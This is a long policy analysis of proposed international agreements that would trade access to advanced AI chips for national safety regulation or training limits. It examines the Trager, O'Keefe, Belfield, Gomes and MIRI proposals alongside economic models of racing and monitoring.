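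Climate models tend to obscure this problem. Many treat countries as identical, in which case, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) notes, only the number of signatories matters, not which countries they are. Nordhaus let his regions differ, and some of the heaviest emitters proved hard to recruit. But all of his regions emitted some carbon, so any that joined had something to cut, whereas a country with no frontier AI developer may not.

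A country with a leading AI lab has to give up more under a serious safety rule than one that only has to pass a law. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, gives a sense of how much more. In its scenario, AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have had in that period, or about two months' worth. The risk figures are assumptions taken from a forecasting group's worked example, so the result is only as reliable as the scenario.

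The reward may make the imbalance worse. *International Agreements on AI Safety* says that sharing AI resources could draw in states that are not at the forefront, and that states at the forefront might also like this because it could enlarge their market abroad. That would give the leading states a reason to supply member countries without giving them a reason to regulate their own developers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that mainly use it can leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers.

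A country without a frontier developer can still host one. If only the leading countries had strict rules, a developer could rent or build a data centre somewhere laxer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls such a place a compute haven. Recruiting the Gulf states would close the most obvious havens. Rules are also easier to pass before a country has an AI industry to lobby against them. Recruiting these countries would improve safety, but mostly as a precaution, and only if the leading developers face rules that they would want to escape.

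The club could try to allocate chips to each country according to the risk it removes. The largest allocations would then go to countries that limit a frontier AI programme, which would give other countries a reason to start one so that they could get chips for stopping it.

### Why one careless developer matters more than one polluter

A ton of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it. If nine countries out of ten each avoid 100 tons, together they avoid 900 tons, whatever the tenth does. Economists call emissions cuts a summation good, because the total is the sum of what everyone contributes. The outcome of a weakest-link good depends on whoever contributes least. A sea wall, for example, protects only as well as its lowest stretch. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* sets out a version of this classification by Scott Barrett, the economist whose work on treaties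 Nordhaus drew on. The classification also includes goods that need only a single best effort, such as deflecting an asteroid, and goods that need mutual restraint, such as nuclear non-proliferation.

AI safety has features of both. One country can discover a safety technique and publish it for everyone. But if a single developer can release a pathogen or lose control of a system that spreads, preventing the disaster is closer to a weakest-link good.

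Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that following the club's rules cuts a developer's chance to 1 percent. With no members, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65 percent. The first developer to join lowers it by less than 4 points, to about 62 percent. Once nine have joined, it is 18 percent, and the tenth lowers it by another 8 points, to just under 10 percent. Partial membership still helps, but the last developer to join reduces the risk more than twice as much as the first, whereas equal cuts in carbon emissions would count the same in any order. If the last holdout is also more reckless than the others, it accounts for an even larger share of the remaining risk.

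This both helps and hinders a club. Free-riding is less tempting with a weakest-link good, because a country that relaxes its safety efforts also reduces its own protection. The last holdout in the example would cut its own risk nearly in half by joining. But members gain little until nearly every country has joined, so a few firm refusals can discourage the rest. With AI, the holdout may also be staying out because it hopes to win a race.

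Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that race to a model of three competing labs. When the labs race, the scenario takes 18 months from start to end, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4 percent. If one lab slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every lab to put a quarter of its compute into safety, without limiting the race, still leaves the chance of catastrophe at 54 percent.

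### What cheaper compute does to safety

Developers would use the chips to build the systems that the club worries about, and their competitors would respond. The discussion so far has treated chips only as a reward and ignored these effects. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects safety when developers compete.

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The two grow as follows:

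performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how fast the results grow with compute. The important term is θ, which sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Its safety score is the odds of avoiding disaster, so a score of 9 means a 90 percent chance. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one. Jensen and colleagues ran one version of the model in which any developer can cause the disaster and another in which only the winner can.

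The paper's equations were too complex to solve by algebra, so it computes the developers' best strategies for many combinations of values. It calls the results robust observations rather than mathematical proofs.

When all developers are alike, more expensive compute makes the world safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if it is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, a developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance lowers the odds of safety by 29 percent, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. If θ is 0.5 instead, the same doubling raises the odds by 19 percent. Cheap chips could therefore help or harm safety depending on θ, and the evidence on its value was thin when the paper was written.

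A club would give its members chips and make them harder for outsiders to get, in effect charging members less. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough discount for one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can spend on safety without losing its lead. This holds only if the developer cares about winning and not about performance for its own sake. A smaller discount can make a safe outcome less likely, because it intensifies the race without putting one developer securely ahead.

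Whether to help the more careful developer also depends on how the two developers differ. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is very hard while the other thinks it trivial, the discount should go to the worried one. When their views differ only somewhat, giving it to the worried one often lowers safety. If the careful developer would suffer more from a disaster, it is often better to help the reckless one. A reckless developer feels less pressure to cut corners on safety when it is ahead than when it is trying to catch up, and its careful competitor won't cut as many corners in response.

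A chip club is worrying when moderately careful members have a modest advantage over an outsider that is close behind. However, the discounts in Jensen and colleagues' model come without conditions. They left to future research a contract in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute, which is essentially the club's bargain. Such a contract would stop members from spending the whole discount on speed, but it would not calm the outsider. Developers in the model also cannot enter or leave the race, so it cannot show who would accept the contract.

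### Paying a rival in chips

The bargain is most delicate when the buyer is a rival and the promise is to stop advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, with no chips on offer. Each country joins if it gains more from a joint pause than its share of the cost of monitoring, and the monitoring has to be good enough that secret cheating isn't worth the risk.

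A pause is hard to sustain because, if the follower cheats, the leader needs time to find out and restart before it falls behind. Because data centres keep growing, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. The less time there is, the more monitoring the countries need, and in Gan's main example the burden outweighs the benefit after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts about 25 months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide some of them, so the direction of these effects deserves more weight than the dates.

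Sending chips as a reward would make an agreement harder to reach. Gan did not model such a reward, but he did model a better-equipped follower. A follower that has as much research computing as the leader, starts six months behind and copies nothing catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's baseline monitoring cost the countries would never agree to begin. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible again.

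A club that wants a rival to pause would therefore do better to offer something the rival cannot use for research. Renting it computing power that runs finished models, and that the supplier can switch off, would shorten the catch-up time less than shipping chips would. But it would also make the rival more dependent on its supplier, which raises r and L, the two quantities most likely to make it refuse.

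## Which proposals trade chips for safety regulation?

Three proposals set out in some detail how a country could earn access to chips by regulating AI. In 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager of Oxford University and eleven co-authors, suggested an International AI Organization to certify countries whose rules met a common standard. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace followed in 2024. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and posted in 2025. Under the agreement, a country could import large numbers of the best chips only if an international agency had found its AI regulation adequate.

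| | International AI Organization | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | As many states as a global summit can bring together, or a smaller group | The United States and its democratic allies | The United States and the allies that supply chips |
| Members promise to | License large models, developers and data centres, and perhaps restrict trade with uncertified countries | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous AI from outsiders | Regulate frontier AI to the agency's standards and track their best chips |
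| Who checks | The organization, which certifies countries | Experts from a central body, and other members | An agency that also checks companies and data centres |
| Members receive | Free trade in AI goods, and perhaps chips | Chips and cloud computing, plus help for poorer members | Large imports of the best chips |
| Outsiders lose | Markets for goods made with AI, and perhaps chips | Chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models | Large imports of the best chips |
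| After a breach | The country loses its certificate | The members expel it | Imports stop until it complies again |

### Who founds the club, and who may join

O'Keefe and Belfield would begin with the countries that control the chip supply. Those countries already coordinate export controls, so neither scheme has to build a coalition from scratch. Trager and colleagues would prefer a global summit that led to agreement on the organization's structure within six months, but they recommend that a smaller group start in parallel. A smaller group could move faster and share secrets more easily. It might also speed up the wider talks, because other states would see that it could go ahead without them. But states that had no part in writing the rules would have less reason to respect them.

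To reduce that problem, O'Keefe wants the countries expecting benefits to help design the package from the start. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology, and giving other seats to states without frontier developers.

The hardest membership question is whether to include China. O'Keefe concedes that his scheme will be much weaker if China builds an independent chip industry and doesn't join. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard law student's article in JOLT Digest, argues for inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded, because they might otherwise form a rival coalition. If that is right, the invitation should come early, because such a country gains less from membership as its own chips improve.

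Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, citing general rivalry, Chinese anger at the American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Yet he also answers the charge that his agreement is antagonistic by saying that China could regain access to chips if others could verify its assurances. Both can be true only if the agency would certify a country it had not admitted, or if the allies later decided to admit China.

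### What members would have to do

Trager and colleagues describe three kinds of licence that a certified country might have to require. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand about its data, training methods and hardware. Companies that train with large amounts of compute would need a second kind, based on their security and past conduct. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need a third. The licences would reinforce one another, because a licensed data centre could not provide computing power to an unlicensed developer.

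Belfield would start with lighter duties and add stricter ones later. At first, companies would notify the government before any training run above 10^26 FLOP, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of their safety tests. Later they might need official approval before training, protection against hackers working for foreign states, inspections of their data centres and independent tests before release.

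The two thresholds are a hundred times apart. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twenty times the lower threshold and a fifth of the higher one. The thresholds could also move in opposite directions. Belfield expects governments to raise his as systems grow, so that only a few companies ever fall under the rules. Trager and colleagues would adjust theirs for better algorithms, which suggests lowering it, since a developer could reach the same capability with less compute.

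O'Keefe combines regulation with two other promises. The states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to pay for programmes that spread its benefits, especially to poorer members. All members would also have to deny outsiders the means to build or obtain high-risk systems, including by guarding AI models against theft. He treats all three promises as one package because each supports the others. For example, the shared benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation. The Harvard commentary in JOLT Digest questions what the United States would gain from sharing its best technology, since recipients could give nothing in return or use it against the United States. It answers that China might otherwise make the offer first.

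Governments' own AI projects are a gap in these promises. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect military arms control to take longer. A certified country could therefore buy chips and train a military system on them without breaking its commitments. O'Keefe says his scheme probably works best if private companies do most frontier development. A government may find it harder to regulate its own projects, and it may be lenient with companies it regards as national champions.

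### Certifying a country or inspecting a company

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries rather than companies because leading developers and their governments don't want foreign inspectors to learn the developers' methods. National regulators would oversee the companies, and the international organization would check whether each country had adopted the standards and was able to enforce them. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies instead, which would make joining easier.

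This arrangement protects secrets, but it relies on each government to be honest about its own industry. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared his agency's work to inspecting a lift, where few passengers would be reassured by a notice that the building's owner had done the inspection.

Belfield's agency would examine companies and data centres more directly, and might eventually send inspectors into them. It would start with less intrusive checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised and whether its security matched that policy. He expects inspections to take much longer to arrange, as they did at the IAEA, which adopted its model inspection agreement thirteen years after it was founded. He describes the choice between certifying countries and inspecting companies as a matter of degree.

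Certifying countries has been tried in finance. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money laundering in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. This suggests that outside review can change a country's laws, but its effect on crime is unclear because, as they note, trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

### Combining import bans with chip controls

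Trager and colleagues would let states combine import restrictions, like a carbon club's, with export controls, like a chip club's. A certified country would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips, AI models and other inputs to those countries. The import ban is the core of the plan and the export controls are optional, although the organization could make both a condition of certification.

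For example, a car company in an uncertified country that designs its cars' brakes with an AI system trained there could not sell those cars in a certified country. If the export controls were in force too, developers in its country could not buy the chips to train a better system. A competitor in a certified country that used the same AI system would also lose its export markets, because the rule depends on where developers trained the AI and not only on who sells the car. Companies elsewhere would therefore have a reason to avoid AI from uncertified countries.

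The import ban would add the most pressure on a country with its own chip industry, which can eventually replace foreign chips but not foreign customers. But as more companies use AI to design and run their products, a ban on goods made with uncertified AI comes closer to a ban on all of a country's goods, which would raise prices for members. Customs officers also cannot tell which AI system a manufacturer used. Trager and colleagues point to schemes that track certified timber through the supply chain, but acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

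Trager and colleagues argue that existing trade law already allows such restrictions, whereas Nordhaus assumed that governments would have to amend it for his carbon tariff. WTO rules contain exceptions for measures that protect life and health or national security. Members would probably have to show that the bans had an important purpose, that they helped achieve it, and that no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably pass this test, partly because they would follow internationally agreed standards. Without an agreed standard, that defence is weaker. A ban on a dangerous product is also easier to defend than a ban on a harmless one designed with uncertified AI.

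Under the report's outline, a country would need certification to receive advanced AI inputs such as chips, but certification would not guarantee them, because current export controls also depend on other factors. A country could therefore pass every law the organization required and still not get its chips. The arrangement would then fail one test of a genuine offer, which is that a state that meets the terms receives the reward.

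The plan is stronger on enforcement. Governments often hesitate to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because punishment is costly and each would rather leave it to others. If certification required every member to write the trade restrictions into its own law, the restrictions would apply by default to any country that lost its certificate. A government that wanted to spare the offender would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that if a key market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

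They also cite a 2022 review of international treaties, which found that agreements tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This supports using trade penalties, but perhaps less than it seems to, because governments may attach them mainly to goals they already take seriously.

### What a member could keep after leaving

O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefits could make his proposed club unstable. A state might join, collect chips and copies of advanced models, then break the rules and keep both, which would give it the means to build the kind of dangerous system the club was meant to prevent.

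Expulsion from the club deprives a member of computing power faster if the member rents it than if it buys chips. Suppose a member state buys 50,000 chips a year and each stays useful for four years. After four purchases it owns 200,000 useful chips. If the club then expels it, it still has 150,000 useful chips a year later and 100,000 the year after that. If it had rented the same computing power in other members' data centres, it would lose all of it on the day it was expelled.

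O'Keefe's other benefits also differ in how much a departing state keeps. The club can end subsidised use of a model that runs on a member's servers, but trained engineers stay in the departing state, and nobody can be sure of retrieving a copied model. He wants benefits that give the recipient real capacity and survive its defection. A benefit that is easy to withdraw is worth less to a state that distrusts the supplier.

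Belfield answers that top chips are hard to stockpile because they fall behind within months or years. But using outdated chips reduces a state's ability to compete more than its ability to do harm. A state could leave the agreement and train one dangerous model on the chips it already had.

The proposals give less detail on how a state would lose its membership. O'Keefe would expel states that did not comply, but he doesn't specify who would decide. Belfield would let the participating states reassess a country that returned to compliance, which would give that country a reason to reform. If an expelled state could not rejoin, it would do better to spend its money on smuggling chips or making its own.

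### Building the agreement out of export controls

Belfield would reach the Secure Chips Agreement in four phases:

1. Governments give each top chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features to new chips, such as a way to confirm their location.
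4. Governments withhold large quantities of top chips from states that do not take part in the international agency or do not meet its standards.

Only the fourth phase concerns how a buyer regulates AI. The first three would help any government that wanted to prevent smuggling, even one with no interest in safety. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because the suppliers can strengthen their current controls and decide about the safety condition later. But they could also complete the first three phases and end up with a better system for denying chips, without any safety condition.

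He expects suppliers to take the last step because of the risk of compute havens, which are countries with lax rules that developers might move to. A haven would take business from suppliers with strict rules and expose them to the danger from anything developers built there, so he sees little reason for them to sell it chips. This argument depends on the suppliers having strict rules at home, since a country with lax rules has less to fear from a haven's competition.

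Belfield concedes that his agreement would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and new chip industries. He replies that the present controls already do this, and that smuggling was small when he wrote. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites an American case in which one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is a small share of Nvidia's total sales, but it counts only what one network moved before the authorities caught it. Belfield also overlooks that a safety condition would threaten the access of some states that can now buy chips, giving them a new reason to look elsewhere.

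Another objection is that the agreement would divide the world into states that are allowed to have a powerful technology and states that are not, as critics say the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Belfield narrows this objection by applying the rule only to state-of-the-art AI chips. In an earlier paper, he and his co-authors estimated that these made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Most trade in electronics would therefore continue as before, but that would not reassure a government that wanted the restricted chips.

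He argued that the plan would not antagonise China because American controls already cut it off from all advanced chips, so any conditional offer would be an improvement. The cutoff is no longer complete, since the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200. If the agreement also covered those sales, China would lose its current ability to buy the chips without certification.

### Newer designs

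Later proposals have changed how a club would punish members and which rules it would start with. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes suggests a multilateral body that would certify compliance with the help of checks built into chips. Its first rules would require records of large training runs and regular reports from the hardware, and would prevent unauthorised copies of the most capable models, but they would not limit what anyone could train. This is closer to a bargain over verification than one over regulation, though Gomes expects the body to add rules as trust grows.

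The penalties would rise in steps. A first breach would bring closer monitoring and an order to fix the problem. A state that persisted would have its certification suspended, and a serious or repeated breach would go to an enforcement body. Other states could then restrict exports to the offending state or exclude it from shared computing. Graduated penalties reduce the chance that a member loses its chips over a minor or disputed fault. That risk was one reason states were discouraged from joining in the test above.

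Gomes also tries to answer the objection about unfair hierarchy. Regional organizations such as the African Union and Mercosur would do some of the checking, and no single government could switch off another's chips. These safeguards might reassure buyers, but they would require the United States to give up some of its freedom to act alone.

He also suggests attaching the condition to the chip instead of the country. Governments would relax export restrictions for manufacturers that built certified safety features into their chips. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to cooperate, and the buying country would not need to pass any law. But developers in that country could still release an untested model, unless the chips could detect and prevent it.

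Gomes also describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a UN-convened agency. The United States and China would begin negotiating immediately, and a first version of the agency would be in place by 2028. O'Keefe would build a group of allies first and perhaps admit China later. Robinson's approach is riskier because a refusal by either country could stop the whole plan, but it would start with the two countries that have most of the world's AI computing power.

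### Is there a standard to certify against?

A certifier needs a standard, and in late 2026 governments had still not agreed on one for frontier AI. Trager and colleagues made their proposed organization depend on sufficient international consensus, and O'Keefe left the content of the standards open. Belfield was more optimistic. He expected government safety institutes to test new models during 2025 and turn their shared practice into standards, and he saw compute thresholds worldwide converging around 10^26 FLOP.

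That convergence was weaker than he suggested. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as Gomes notes. That is a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American executive order, which is no longer in force. China has had rules for generative AI since August 2023, but no common body decides whether Chinese, European and American rules are equivalent.

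Even a shared threshold would determine only which models receive scrutiny, not how safe they must be. It would also miss some dangerous changes to models. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers, for less than 20 cents, weakened a commercial model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples. A country could license every large training run and still host many models whose safeguards users had removed.

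Secrecy makes a good standard harder to write. Trager and colleagues think regulators could agree on some tests without access to trade secrets, such as whether a system will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack. Other tests require knowledge that leading developers won't share. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, regulators would want to lower their compute threshold, but explaining why could reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, though they expect this to be less persuasive.

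A club could still begin by requiring procedures. Outsiders can check whether a country makes developers report large training runs, requires independent tests and has a regulator with the power to stop a release. These requirements would give states clear conditions to meet in return for chips, though meeting them would not show that the models were safe.

### Would the suppliers accept their own rules?

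Other countries are unlikely to accept supplier countries withholding chips for safety if the suppliers don't regulate their own AI developers. The Netherlands is in the best position because the EU's AI Act applies there. Japan and South Korea helped form an international network of government AI safety institutes, but joining it does not oblige a country to regulate. Belfield does not name Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, among the network's founders.

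The United States matters most, since it has the leading developers and its export law covers most of the supply chain. According to the commentary in JOLT Digest, it has no comprehensive federal AI law and relies heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This power would resemble the last stage of Belfield's domestic regulation. But the bill was still a draft. It would also override state AI laws, so its effect on safety would depend on how strict the federal rules were.

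It is also hard to see who would punish the United States for breaking the club's rules. The main penalty in Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement is the loss of chips, which matters less to the United States because its law controls most of them. American allies supply essential machines and factories. Belfield considers whether they could withhold these to avoid exclusion from an American AI project, but he doubts that the East Asian allies would risk it, because they rely on American protection. Under the import ban suggested by Trager and colleagues, other members could in principle refuse goods made with uncertified American AI. It is doubtful that they would dare, because their own companies use American AI too.

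Congress has been working on chip rules that depend on the buyer's country and the chip's power. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require exporters to get a licence for chips above one power threshold and bar them from selling chips above a higher threshold to countries of concern (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). By December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. If it became law in that form, the administration could not offer China those chips in return for safety rules during the ban.

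## Which proposals trade chips for limits on training?

A country that accepts a training limit gives up building the most capable AI it can, along with any gains in trade, science or military power that system would have brought, and has to trust that its rivals are holding back too. Under a safety standard, it may still build the system as long as it passes the tests. The chip access offered for a training limit must therefore make up for a possible strategic loss, which could be far larger than the cost of running tests.

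### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper includes a full treaty text and notes on each article. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has almost the same rules on chip sales.

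The team thinks nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and it wants to stop progress towards one, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which would make decisions only when both agreed. They could admit other countries to the Council, but ordinary members would have no vote.

The draft sets three limits:

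- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and must let officials see the code and data.

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much computation as the first limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit. Belfield would only ask developers to notify their government when a training run reaches 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's team would forbid training. The team chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much computation would make a model dangerous.

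Inspectors can enforce the limits only if they know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities, under constant monitoring. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about a quadrillion operations a second in a standard number format. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The draft agreement includes calculations of how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the limits, assuming the chips run at half their top speed in a faster, less precise format.

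| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

A small company with 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level, while a large data centre could pass it in an afternoon. Companies could keep their chips and go on selling AI services with them, as long as they didn't use them for banned training.

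A limit on computation alone would steadily weaken as software improves. The team cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and faster AI chips, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

### What members would receive

Article VI sets out the chip offer. By default, chip sales between members would be approved and sales to outsiders refused. The coalition would track each chip to a declared facility. Even between members, a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole Council.

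In a later post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI adds two benefits. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs paid. Under the draft, Council members would also fund the coalition's regular budget, so a small country could join without contributing to it.

A country with no frontier developer would give up little, but it could still find the terms intrusive. For example, if its government wanted to train a modest model in the national language, it might have to show the training data to officials and get permission from two foreign powers.

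The reward could also shrink after a country joins. The Council may cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to prevent members from stockpiling them. A member with approval to buy chips might then be unable to get them because of the cap. The restrictions on chip research would keep members' chips from improving much, so any outsider with its own chip industry could catch up more easily.

Members might even lose the right to run some AI systems. Under the draft agreement, governments would need to control how people run AI, as well as how they train it, if developers had already trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research. The team did not think existing systems were clearly that capable in August 2025. By July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies were asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP, a Washington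 think tank. If their concern is justified, a coalition formed now might have to restrict running AI, the main use of chips that it promised to members.

The two founders, China and the United States, would gain different things from the offer. China would gain a presumption of approval for chips that Congress is trying to keep from it. The United States would get no chips it couldn't already buy and, the team concedes, would give up its lead in AI. Its main gain would be China's restraint, so it would have reason to agree only if it feared superintelligence more than losing that lead. In 2025, the team thought neither government was worried enough to agree.

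### What refusal would cost

Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services developed in those countries and restrict the raw materials and other inputs that their AI industries need. If a country already owned many advanced chips and still refused to join, members could add economic sanctions and visa bans.

As a last resort, members could take what the draft calls protective actions. If a state inside or outside the coalition appeared to be building superintelligence, they could sabotage its projects with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would normally try sanctions first. They would have to explain their purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and they could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

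The draft agreement presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so on paper an outsider that trained a model the size of GPT-4 could be attacked. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

This plan relies more on coercion than on reward. Its notes describe the right to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join, so part of a member's reward is safety from a threat made by the other members. A country that refused the chips would not be free to build a rival AI programme without them, whereas under Nordhaus's carbon club a country could pay the tariff and keep burning coal.

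If a training limit would cost a state more than access to chips is worth, the state will join only if it expects the penalties for staying out to exceed the difference. In the invented example used earlier, reliable enough access to chips was worth $1.6 billion a year to a Gulf state, which joined because safety rules cost it only $1 billion. If a training limit raised that cost to $4 billion by ruling out the state's plans for a national AI developer, the state would join only if it expected penalties of more than $2.4 billion a year for staying out. A tougher limit would require larger penalties.

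### The terms for leaving

A member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping the coalition make sure the member could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would also have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Council approved, or destroy them. After leaving, the country could still face protective actions.

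This rule is meant to stop a state from joining, buying chips and walking away with them.

But the rule also makes it a bigger commitment to join. For South Korea, leaving could mean giving up its high-bandwidth memory factories. A government might hesitate to sign if its successors could withdraw only by dismantling a major industry.

The rule would be weakest against the most important members, the United States and China. If the United States withdrew, it would have to destroy its AI data centres or surrender their chips under the supervision of China, the other founder. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to that after deciding that the country's supreme interests required it to leave. The team acknowledges this problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The team mentions stronger measures,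 such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but leaves them out of the draft.

### Whether partial membership is enough

Some critics say a halt is pointless unless every country joins, because the rest could overtake the members. MIRI replies that a coalition can succeed without some countries if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and the cloud services that rent them out.

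Both the United States and China would have to take part. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused but did nothing about others, the next developer would reach their level in perhaps two years. The claim is therefore only that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could manage without smaller countries.

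Such a coalition could stop outsiders from buying new advanced chips, and the ones they already had would wear out. Members would monitor any computing power they rented out, and their citizens could not legally fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere in the world. If an outsider still tried to build a dangerous system, intelligence agencies would look for it and members could sabotage it.

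MIRI lists several ways outsiders could still undermine the coalition. One is the burden of monitoring them, which is heaviest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. MIRI expects the large economies to carry most of this early burden, which is reasonable, since they already have satellites and intelligence services. But small countries may then put off joining until others have done most of the work.

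Researchers could move to countries that refuse to join the agreement. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so even a few departures could help a non-member a great deal. It proposes discouraging researchers from travelling to these countries, threatening them with arrest for banned work, and paying for new jobs in safer research. The jobs are probably more useful for researchers who have not left yet. Those who have left would be hard to arrest in a country that had refused to join and wanted their skills. Members could also cheat by secretly moving research to a non-member.

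Companies outside the coalition could charge less because they would not have to pay for monitoring or safety work. Companies in countries thinking of joining would then lobby against joining. MIRI's answer is the import ban, which should appeal to those companies because it protects their home market. But the ban would not protect them in countries that had not joined, where they would have to rely on the chip shortage, which should make it expensive for outside companies to run the best models.

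Better algorithms are the hardest problem. At the team's price, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, roughly a fifth of what the smuggling network in Gomes's example moved. That cluster could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in 12 days, and in about eight months it could match Belfield's estimate of the computation used for GPT-4. The team thinks intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips but is unsure whether they could find one with 1,000.

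That would not be an immediate disaster, because the team set the limit below the level it considers dangerous. But if the computation needed continued to fall by two-thirds each year, those 1,000 chips could do after four years what 81,000 could do at the start. MIRI says a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. This is plausible if progress slows sharply once American and Chinese researchers stop working on better methods. But a single discovery could make the estimate wrong. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, according to research the team cites.

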